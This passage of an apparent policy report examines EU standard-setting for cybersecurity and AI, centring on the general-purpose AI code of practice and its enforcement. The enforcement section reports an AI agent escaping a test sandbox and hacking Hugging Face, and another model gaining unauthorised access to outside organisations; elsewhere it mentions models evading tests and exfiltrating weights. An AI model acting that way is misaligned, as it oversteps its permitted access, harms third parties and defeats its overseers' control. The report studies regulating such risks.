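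On 3 February 2025 the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and ETSI for standards on 41 subjects. The three bodies warned of timing problems in a joint report on 3 December 2025. Seven months later the Commission circulated the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026), which put the changes down to "procedural and technical complexities" and moved most of the deadlines by two months:

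| Subjects | Number | Original deadline | Deadline in the July 2026 draft | Time left before the duties start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based secure design, and handling of vulnerabilities | 2 | 30 August 2026 | 30 October 2026 | 13 months |
| Particular products, such as browsers, routers and smart locks | 26 | 30 October 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 11 months |
| Other general properties, such as secure default settings | 13 | 30 October 2027 | 30 October 2027 | 6 weeks |

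The Commission took comments on the draft until 3 August, less than four weeks before the first of the old deadlines. It had also been slow to change JTC 21's deadlines.

The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, more than 21 months after the request. It sets general principles for managing cybersecurity from a product's design to its retirement. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* describes it as a tool for organising a manufacturer's processes in a more "auditable" way, with the detailed requirements left to the product standards. JTC 21 had also finished its standard on company procedures first, so the preference for procedure isn't unique to AI.

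The order of the deadlines makes sense because the product standards affect companies' costs the most. Makers of ordinary products can assess their own products whether or not a standard exists. Makers of products that the Act calls important, such as browsers, password managers and routers, can generally do so only if they follow a cited standard or an equivalent official scheme. Otherwise they have to hire an outside assessor. If the bodies meet the December 2026 deadline and the Commission takes three months to cite the standards, as it did with EN 18286, manufacturers will have about eight months to apply them.

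Standards on the other 13 subjects have almost no chance of being cited in time. Their deadline is six weeks before the duties begin, and the Commission took about five months to cite EN 18031. In December 2027, a manufacturer of an ordinary connected lamp will probably have to decide for itself what a secure default setting is.

Part of the Act could start without any standards because the law itself specifies what manufacturers must report and how quickly. From 11 September 2026, they have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. Legislators could treat incident reporting by AI developers the same way, so that committees work only on the questions that need standards.

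### When the Commission can write the rules itself

If a committee is late, the Commission can sometimes adopt a common specification, its own technical text. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, permits this for high-risk systems and general-purpose models if two conditions hold:

1. The Commission has requested a harmonised standard, and the request has failed. Either no European body accepted it, or the standard missed its deadline, did not comply with the request, or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights.
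2. The Commission has not cited a standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to within a reasonable period.

Before adopting a common specification, the Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum of outside interests, and a committee of member states votes on the text. A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It is harder to depart from than a standard, because the provider must then show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification.

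A common specification can contain the kind of pass mark that standards committees tend to avoid. In 2022 the Commission adopted specifications for laboratory tests whose errors could spread serious disease. Under these, a test that screens donated blood for HIV must give the correct negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected donors, in a trial of at least 5,000. The Commission could choose such a figure because laboratories had decades of experience with HIV tests and could confirm who was infected. It would have no comparable experience or way to confirm results if it set a pass mark for a model's ability to help someone make a weapon.

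JTC 21 had missed both of its deadlines by the autumn of 2025, so the first condition was met for high-risk systems. It could at least be argued that the second was met too. Yet the European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it valued the standards process because the results reflect the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and that it remained committed to supporting JTC 21. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

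Staffing was probably another reason. About a dozen officials had been enough to review JTC 21's drafts, but writing replacements would have taken many more people, and the Commission would have had to recruit them largely from the same experts. The Commission also insisted that any alternative be ready when the duties began, then set for August 2026. Six months was too short to write, consult on and adopt technical rules for even one of the harder subjects. Guidance is quicker to produce, but a company that follows it gets no presumption of conformity.

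Article 41 has a larger gap for frontier models. The Commission can adopt a common specification under this article only after it has requested a standard and the European standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. It has not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so it can't adopt a common specification for them, however urgent the need. A request with a short deadline would shorten the wait, but the bodies might reasonably object that the Commission had set them up to fail.

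The EU is extending common specifications to other product laws through the Omnibus IV package. The Austrian Parliament's *Omnibus IV (Small mid-caps and digitalisation)* (2026) lists a provisional agreement that went to a Council working group on 29 May 2026. It covers machinery, batteries and protective equipment, among other products, but not AI.

Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warns in *Common Specifications* that extending these specifications before the EU has reformed its standards system risks fragmentation and uncertainty. The agency also wants the EU to settle the copyright question so that the specifications are accessible and compatible with international rules. If the Commission borrowed clauses from an ISO standard, for example, it would be giving away text that ISO's members sell. If it avoided those clauses, companies might have to meet one set of requirements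 in Europe and another elsewhere.

### The October 2026 reform proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the Standardisation Regulation, the 2012 law that governs its dealings with CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Writing for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, Adach (2026) says in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the law has largely worked but has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software.

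According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission proposes to:

- set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, with common specifications as a targeted fallback;
- make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system, under defined conditions and safeguards;
- let companies use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is unfinished;
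- bring in other standards organisations when a need is urgent or highly specialised;
- give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories.

The Commission estimates that the speed measures together would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

Firmer deadlines are the least convincing of the proposed remedies. JTC 21 had clear deadlines and missed them, and CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline for EN 18031. A committee of volunteers whose employers pay for their time can't work faster just because the date is firmer. A deadline might motivate them if the Commission would write the text itself when they missed it, but companies have seen the Commission decline to do so for AI.

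Interim outputs look more useful. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from public enquiry to legal effect. If the law had given the enquiry draft some weight, companies could have relied on it during that time. They might, however, have built their procedures around clauses that the final version changed. That matters less for AI than for lifts or boilers, because AI developers change their products often.

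Opening standard-setting to other organisations could change who writes the rules. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ's *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis from a Greek open-technology organisation, calls this perhaps the most important change and expects it to reduce delays, because many of the main computing standards already come from groups without official European status. For frontier models, the Commission could turn to a body whose members test models professionally. Such a body might also depend on a few developers for money and access, so the safeguards would be important.

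ΕΕΛΛΑΚ also describes a rule that would require standards organisations to publish a list of all the interested parties that take part in developing each standard. Such a list would have settled much of the dispute over JTC 21's membership. The Commission had told the Ombudsman only eight months earlier that it did not know who employed JTC 21's experts.

### What the standards bodies and industry want

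Most of the organisations that responded to the revision want faster standards but would keep the present system. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology manufacturers, asked for the system to be upgraded rather than replaced. Its *From delay to delivery* (2025) calls for quicker procedures that preserve quality, market relevance and consensus, and for incentives to bring in experts. The consumer group ANEC also preferred focused amendments. In CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, it argues that speed must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency, and asks for a permanent assessment team inside the Commission to replace outside consultants.

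CEN and CENELEC's *European Product Act* supports revising the regulation alongside the EU's general rules on products and market surveillance, so that the three fit together. They took this position in January 2026, before the Commission proposed letting other organisations do some of their work. Their members earn money from selling standards, many of which the proposal would make free, so CEN and CENELEC have more to lose than their public support for reform suggests.

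BusinessEurope, the main federation of European employers, had pressed for speed before the revision began. Its director general called faster processes a prerequisite for private investment in *Ability to lead on global standards crucial for EU's competitiveness*, a response to the Commission's 2022 standardisation strategy. BusinessEurope also responded to the consultation on the regulation itself in December 2025.

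KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, notes in *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* that the European Commission counts slow standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. It adds that the drive for simpler rules and greater competitiveness gave the reform new impetus. A reform with that origin will presumably favour whatever helps companies sell products sooner. It might also speed up requirements that catch dangerous products, but that was not its main purpose.

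Small firms fear losing influence. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) reports a warning from the association SMEunited that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. In December, Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and a builders' federation, welcomed the proposal's aims but asked for stronger representation. More organisations writing standards would mean more meetings, which large companies can staff more easily.

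### Would four years be quick enough?

The digital standards that the Commission has requested recently already take less than four years:

| Standard | Request | Publication | Citation | Time from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18031, radio equipment | August 2022 | August 2024 | January 2025 | 30 months to citation |
| EN 18286, AI quality management | May 2023 | July 2026 | October 2026 | 41 months to citation |
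| First Cyber Resilience Act standard | February 2025 | November 2026 | Still to come at publication | 21 months to publication |

The measured development time depends on the starting date. EN 18286 took more than five years if counted from the creation of JTC 21, two years before the committee's first request. An average of six years may include such preparation, as well as standards that nobody needed quickly. Either way, cutting the average to four years would mostly bring slower fields up to the pace of these three, which was too slow to meet the original timetables.

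Four years is too long to write a standard for frontier models if it depends on what the models can do. Suppose the Commission had requested a safety standard for models like ChatGPT in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT was released, and the committee had taken four years. At the start, ChatGPT answered typed questions and often invented facts. By the time the committee finished, developers were selling models that operate computers and write and run their own code. The committee would have had to either reopen its draft several times, which would have taken longer, or publish a standard for a kind of product that hardly anyone still sold.

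Revising the standard could cause further delays. The Commission cites a particular edition, so a new edition needs a new assessment and decision, which can take months. A committee that could update its list of tests every month would still have to wait for the Commission, and developers might have replaced the model by then.

One possible way round this is to refer to information that other people keep up to date, as EN 18031's rule on known vulnerabilities does. A frontier standard could require a model to withstand attacks that researchers have already published. But a manufacturer can usually fix a known software flaw completely, while a slightly different prompt often still works after a developer blocks one jailbreak. The standard would have to specify how many variations the developer must try and how many may succeed.

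Any help from the reform will also take time. The Commission announced it in January 2025 (European Commission, 2025) and finished its impact assessment at the end of May 2026, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. Parliament and the Council now have to agree on the text. They took almost 17 months to adopt the 2012 regulation after the Commission proposed it. At that speed, the new regulation would become law around March 2028, after the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses have started.

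If the Commission requested a frontier-model standard in January 2027 and work moved at the pace of EN 18031, the standard would be cited in mid-2029. A four-year project would finish in January 2031. Interim outputs could bring some requirements into use much sooner, provided that legislators keep those outputs in the final law and the Commission requests the standard without waiting for that law to pass.

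## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

While JTC 21 was missing its deadlines for standards on high-risk systems, the EU produced rules for frontier models through a code of practice. The AI Act required the AI Office to organise this voluntary document, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. The code was published just over nine months after its opening meeting, whereas EN 18286, JTC 21's first standard, took 38 months from the Commission's request.

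The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classifies the code as a "co-regulatory instrument", meaning that companies and public authorities share the work of regulating. The code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. When the code came out, the experts who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk.

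### Nine months of drafting

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. About a thousand participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, could comment on the drafts. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the final text along with a statement by the chairs of the safety groups.

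| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | Deadline in the AI Act, which the drafters miss |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the member states' AI Board find the code adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin |

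The drafters missed their deadline by ten weeks but finished before the duties began. The adequacy finding, roughly the code's equivalent of citation, took three weeks, while EN 18286 waited three months. The comparison is fair because both documents mainly describe procedures that a company must follow.

The code was drafted faster than a European Standard mainly because it did not require consensus. The chairs read the comments and then decided what to write, so nobody could delay the text by objecting to it. The consultations were also short. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave participants until 30 March to respond, less than three weeks, whereas a European Standard normally spends twelve weeks in public enquiry. The drafters could also work from safety frameworks that several developers had already published.

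The Act also gave everyone involved a reason to finish the code on time. If it was not ready by 2 August 2025, or the AI Office found it inadequate, Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules for these models itself. The Commission would not have had to wait for a standardisation request to fail, as it must before adopting a common specification.

### Disputes over the drafting

Because 13 people had the final say, access to them mattered. Corporate Europe Observatory complained in April 2025 that model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The Act itself gives developers a privileged place. It says the AI Office may invite them to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society and academics "may support the process". The chairs needed information from developers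 about how they test models and what they could realistically do before a release, but developers had an obvious interest in keeping the requirements loose.

Critics thought they could see the effect in the third draft, which divided risks into a short list that every developer had to assess and a longer list that developers could choose to consider. The optional list included risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the drafters had made a legal duty voluntary.

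The final text partly reversed this. Developers must now follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, and must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But the developer still decides whether any of these counts as systemic for its model. A developer could examine discrimination, conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, and go no further. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports that reading, which limited the drafters' freedom. The chairs wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints".

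Some critics also question whether unelected experts should write rules of this importance. Parliament never voted on the code, although the drafters presented their progress to one of its working groups, according to the European Parliament. The reply is that Parliament and the Council provided for codes of practice in the Act, and that the duties come from the Act, not from the chairs. The process was also much more open to outsiders than the standards process in JTC 21. Anyone could read the published drafts for free and look up who was responsible for each chapter.

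### From a safety framework to a decision

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a developer training a model that is unusually good at biology first writes a framework explaining how it will assess its models' risks and what it will do about them. The developer must specify in the framework when it will run quick tests during development, for instance each time it has used a certain amount of computing power. It must also forecast when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. The forecast can be a range of dates, but the developer must state its assumptions. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the developer approving it.

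Next, the developer identifies the systemic risks. Every developer has to consider four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. One scenario for the biology model might involve a student with some laboratory training who wants to grow a dangerous virus.

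The developer then tests the model. Testers can easily underestimate a model if they use it clumsily or if it performs worse when it detects a test, so the code requires them to get at least as much performance out of it as the people in the scenario could. If the student could connect the model to a search engine and retrain it to ignore its safeguards, the testers should do so too. They need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough time, and the code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods.

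The developer uses the tests and other evidence to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 calls for a number at this step. A frontier developer could also give a number, but that number would mostly be a guess without a record of past attacks.

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the developer compares the model with risk tiers defined in its framework. Each tier must describe measurable capabilities, and the framework must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The developer must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for mistakes, such as tests that missed something. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not proceed. It has to add safeguards, keep the model off the market or restrict it, and then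 repeat the assessment.

The code doesn't say where companies should set the tiers. One company might set its critical tier at a model that noticeably speeds up a trained biologist, and another at a model that takes a complete beginner through every step. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could plausibly justify their choice. The same biology model could then be unacceptable at the first company and acceptable at the second, even though both follow the code.

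### Safeguards, security and outside testers

The safeguards against misuse must be "appropriate" and robust enough to withstand attackers, including people who use jailbreaks or retrain the model. The code lists examples, such as filtering the training data or giving early access only to vetted users, but sets no minimum. For instance, it does not specify how many hours a skilled attacker should need to get past the safeguards.

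The code is much more specific about preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Every developer must aim to protect its unreleased weights against at least insiders and outside teams of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The code lists measures for doing this, including encryption with 256-bit security, multi-factor authentication, background checks for staff with access to the weights, and a review at least every six months of who has that access. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

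Security experts had already agreed on most of these measures, so the drafters could borrow them. One is 802.1X, an IEEE standard for controlling who can join a network. The Copyright chapter requires web crawlers to follow an IETF standard for robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The code is most precise where a consensus standard or settled practice already exists. The drafters had nothing similar to borrow for measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons.

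A developer is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release. They must not depend on the developer financially, and the developer has to give them the same kind of access and time as its own testers. A developer can skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The exception for failed searches is understandable, because few organisations can test whether a model can help with weapons, but it gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started.

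After releasing a model, the developer must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with minimal safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

### Reports, incidents and responsibility

By the time the developer releases the model, it must send the AI Office a Model Report with the results of its tests and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the evidence themselves. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The developer generally has to update the report every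 six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something, such as a serious incident, undermines the report's reasoning.

The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are among the few numbers that apply equally to every company:

| If the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage | 5 days |
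| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Commitment 8 requires the developer to assign responsibility within the company for managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it from the board or a similar body, and independently checking that it is adequate. The code describes one arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient. In it, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, because that person would otherwise be judging their own projects. The developer must also provide enough staff,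 money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". One suggested sign of this is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

The wording of Commitment 8 is hard to enforce. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) tries to make it more concrete by comparing the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It focuses on how the four jobs are assigned, the area it considers most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

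### What the code fixes and what it leaves to the developer

| Subject | What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A review at least every 12 months | When to run quick tests during development |
| Risks | Four that everyone must assess | Whether any others are systemic |
| Testing | Testers must match the skills of likely misusers | Which tests to run, and what a score means |
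| Acceptable risk | At least one measurable tier above the model | Where the tiers lie, and the size of the safety margin |
| Safeguards | They must withstand deliberate attacks | Which ones to use, and how strong they need to be |
| Weight security | A minimum type of attacker, and a list of measures | Whether to defend against stronger attackers, such as governments |
| Outside testing | Independence and adequate access | Whom to appoint |
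| Incidents | Deadlines and contents of reports | How much detail the severity justifies |
| Responsibility | Four jobs that someone must hold | How to organise and fund them |

An inspector could use the middle column to catch a company that reports an incident late, lets the head of research approve their own risk assessment, or releases a model in breach of its own tiers. But there is no score at which every developer has to stop.

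This division of labour helps the code keep up with the technology. The tests, tiers and safeguards become outdated fastest, but they are in documents that each company has to revise at least once or twice a year, so they can change while the code stays the same. Replacing a test in a harmonised standard would take a new edition and a new citation.

The code also defines "state of the art" more demandingly than the Commission's request to JTC 21, which defines it as accepted good practice. In the code, it means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A developer still using the best tests available in July 2025 would therefore fall short once researchers had developed better ones. But researchers disagree about what the forefront is, so a company can defend its choice of test as state of the art, and the AI Office needs people who know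 the research well enough to contradict it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when they have tested enough, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices to make them visible and comparable without dictating them.

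Under the code, the AI Office already sees each company's justification for its risk tiers and the safety margin it has left. Officials could compare the frameworks and ask the company with the weakest biology tier why its rivals stop earlier. But developers have to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders can't easily make the same comparison. The AI Office would also have to argue that the weakest tier is not "appropriate" under the code, which is harder than showing that a model failed a fixed test.

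### Legal effect

Article 53 of the AI Act sets documentation and copyright duties for developers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. Under both articles, developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Developers who follow neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

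When it announced the code, the European Commission promised that signatories would have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Under its guidelines from the same month, the Commission will focus on whether signatories are following the code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

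A signatory does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited standard, so the burden of proof does not shift to the Commission. According to the code's objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that follows the code when it tests for biological risks has good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still conclude that its tests did not satisfy Article 55.

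Because the code lets companies set their own risk tiers, its weaker legal effect is probably an advantage. A presumption of conformity would protect a company that had set its tiers too high, as long as it had met every requirement in the code. Without that presumption, the AI Office can accept that a company wrote a framework, defined measurable tiers and stayed below them, and still challenge the level at which it set them. The drawback is that companies have less legal certainty.

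### Updating the code

The AI Act says only that the AI Office should encourage and facilitate the review of codes, particularly as standards emerge. In their statement, the chairs asked the Commission for a review about every two years, less thorough than the original drafting. They also asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases, and for continuous guidance from the AI Office on how to comply as new developments arise.

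The code's text seems not to have changed since July 2025. The Commission's report on Commitment 8, published in October 2026, still describes the three measures as the original code did. The chairs' two-year cycle would put the first review in mid-2027, so it is not overdue. By then the AI Office will presumably have seen enough frameworks and Model Reports to know which provisions companies interpret most loosely.

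The chairs were more worried about the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. They had written the Safety and Security chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. According to estimates they cited, hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and much of the chapter would be excessive for a model far behind the leaders. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

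### Who signed, and how they interpret it together

By February 2026 the code had 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The signatories include most of the leading Western developers, but many are small companies without a model near the frontier, so the Safety and Security chapter reaches fewer than 29 companies.

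Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially on copyright, so the safety commitments were not the main obstacle for every reluctant company. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories. All of these companies have the same duties under the Act if they offer their models in the EU, but the AI Office has to assess each one's own method of compliance.

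On 2 February 2026 the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs, to help the companies apply the code consistently. The Taskforce can settle questions much faster than anyone could amend the code, and it had met four times by mid-July.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the meeting of 17 July 2026. The AI Office explained how developers can learn about risks by analysing how people use a model after release. Participants also discussed the "marginal-risk" clauses that some developers have put in their frameworks. These clauses allow a company to go ahead with a more dangerous model if a competitor has already released something similar, on the grounds that its own model would add little to the total risk. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate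 safeguards.

Marginal-risk clauses could remove much of the protection in Commitment 4, which allows a developer to proceed only if the risks from its model are acceptable. If two companies each cite the other's models, both can keep releasing models that neither would have considered acceptable alone. The AI Office's answer discourages this but does not forbid it. The answer also came from a meeting between the office and the companies it regulates, where nobody was responsible for arguing for a stricter reading. Companies often dominate standards committees too, but those committees usually include at least a consumer group or a trade union.

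### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties. The Act gave companies this period to work with the AI Office on meeting the requirements (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, two days before the period ended, OpenAI set out how its practices fit the code.

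Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and require companies to correct problems. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the "simple request for information" was more complicated than its title suggested. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose or posed systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Companies with systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

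The code is a reference point even for companies that rejected it, since they have to explain how their own measures address the same issues. The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended in 2025, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

By then the AI Office had a serious case to deal with. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

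*KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models, all of which the code covers.

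A scientific panel of independent experts, appointed by the Commission in June, contributed some of the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Because the questions cover what happened as well as whether the company has a procedure, the answers could help the AI Office judge whether a framework that looked adequate on paper had worked.

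Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model is released, and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which an agent loose on the internet arguably resembles. Article 55 also requires companies to address risks from a model's development as well as its use.

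The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories promise to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to isolate models in sandboxes so they can't copy themselves elsewhere. They also promise to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If the exemption applies, OpenAI's promise to do more during testing may have no legal force.

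The AI Office also has few people to pursue such cases. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the office's AI safety unit has about 40 staff. In 2025 the chairs had called for 100, and for faster hiring and better pay to attract people who might otherwise join the UK's AI Security Institute. After the hacks, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement fell short of what he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology.

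By early December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). An investigation opened then would come about five months after the escape, which is longer than the gap between some drafts of the code but short by the standards of EU enforcement. It would also be the first real test of whether the AI Office can hold a company to a safety level the company chose for itself.

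## What a harmonised standard for general-purpose models could require

The code of practice lets each developer choose its own tests and decide how much risk is acceptable, and it gives no presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard would give that presumption, so authorities would need more exact wording to rely on it. No committee has started writing one, but the EU's criteria for citation suggest that some duties would be much easier to standardise than others.

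### A standard nobody has requested

Article 40 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to request standards "without undue delay" for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission's request of June 2025 covers only high-risk systems. The words "as applicable" seem to give the Commission some discretion over standards for models, though Article 40 doesn't specify how much.

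Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, an article for the news service MLex, that the Commission wanted to test the code of practice and get feedback from companies before moving on to standards. This could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. He warned that by then, technical advances and changes in the law could have made the standards less relevant.

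The European Commission's guidance on AI standards still describes work only on high-risk systems. The European Parliament's research service found no standardisation request for general-purpose models as of October 2026, and no draft request appears to have become public by early December. The 2030 date looks realistic, since even a request in January 2027 would probably not lead to a cited standard before mid-2029.

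There is a decent case for waiting. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026 and is still learning which of the code's measures a company can satisfy on paper while running serious risks. A committee that began now would probably copy the code's measures, including the weak ones. But designing an incident report form does not require years of enforcement experience, so the Commission could first request a short standard on such matters. Article 40 allows this, because the presumption of conformity applies to "parts" of standards and only to the extent that they cover a duty.

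A partial standard would raise a legal question, because developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. If the first standard covered only incident reports, it could be unclear whether the code still counted for model testing. The Commission should ideally settle this before requesting a standard.

### The criteria for citation

The Commission's staff would presumably judge such a standard against the checklist they use for high-risk AI. The European Commission set out the main criteria in its reply to the Ombudsman:

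- The standard should be coherent with EU law, and should neither interpret legal requirements nor repeat them unsuitably.
- The wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Tests should be reproducible and should show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
- Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources.

A committee writing a standard for helmets can meet all of these conditions. It specifies a weight, the height from which to drop it and the largest force that may reach the head. Two laboratories that follow the instructions should then agree on whether a helmet passes.

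EN 18286, the quality management standard for high-risk AI, doesn't fit the last criterion because it concerns how a company organises itself. The Commission still cited it in October 2026, probably because Article 17 of the Act requires a quality management system, which only a company can have. The duties for general-purpose models also fall on the provider, who has to evaluate the model, report incidents and keep the weights safe. The Commission would presumably make the same allowance for a standard covering those duties.

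A harmonised standard might have to interpret the criterion very loosely. If it copied the code's Commitment 8, on staffing and funding risk management, it would regulate a company's resources, which is almost exactly what the checklist rules out.

The criteria on arbitrary choices and reproducible tests are harder to disregard. If a clause lets two companies choose very different levels of safety, a presumption of conformity requires authorities to treat both as compliant unless they can prove otherwise.

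### One duty written three ways

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It doesn't name any. Suppose a committee had to write a clause about dangerous cyber capability, meaning a model's ability to help people break into computer systems. It could word the clause as a benchmark score, a process or an outcome:

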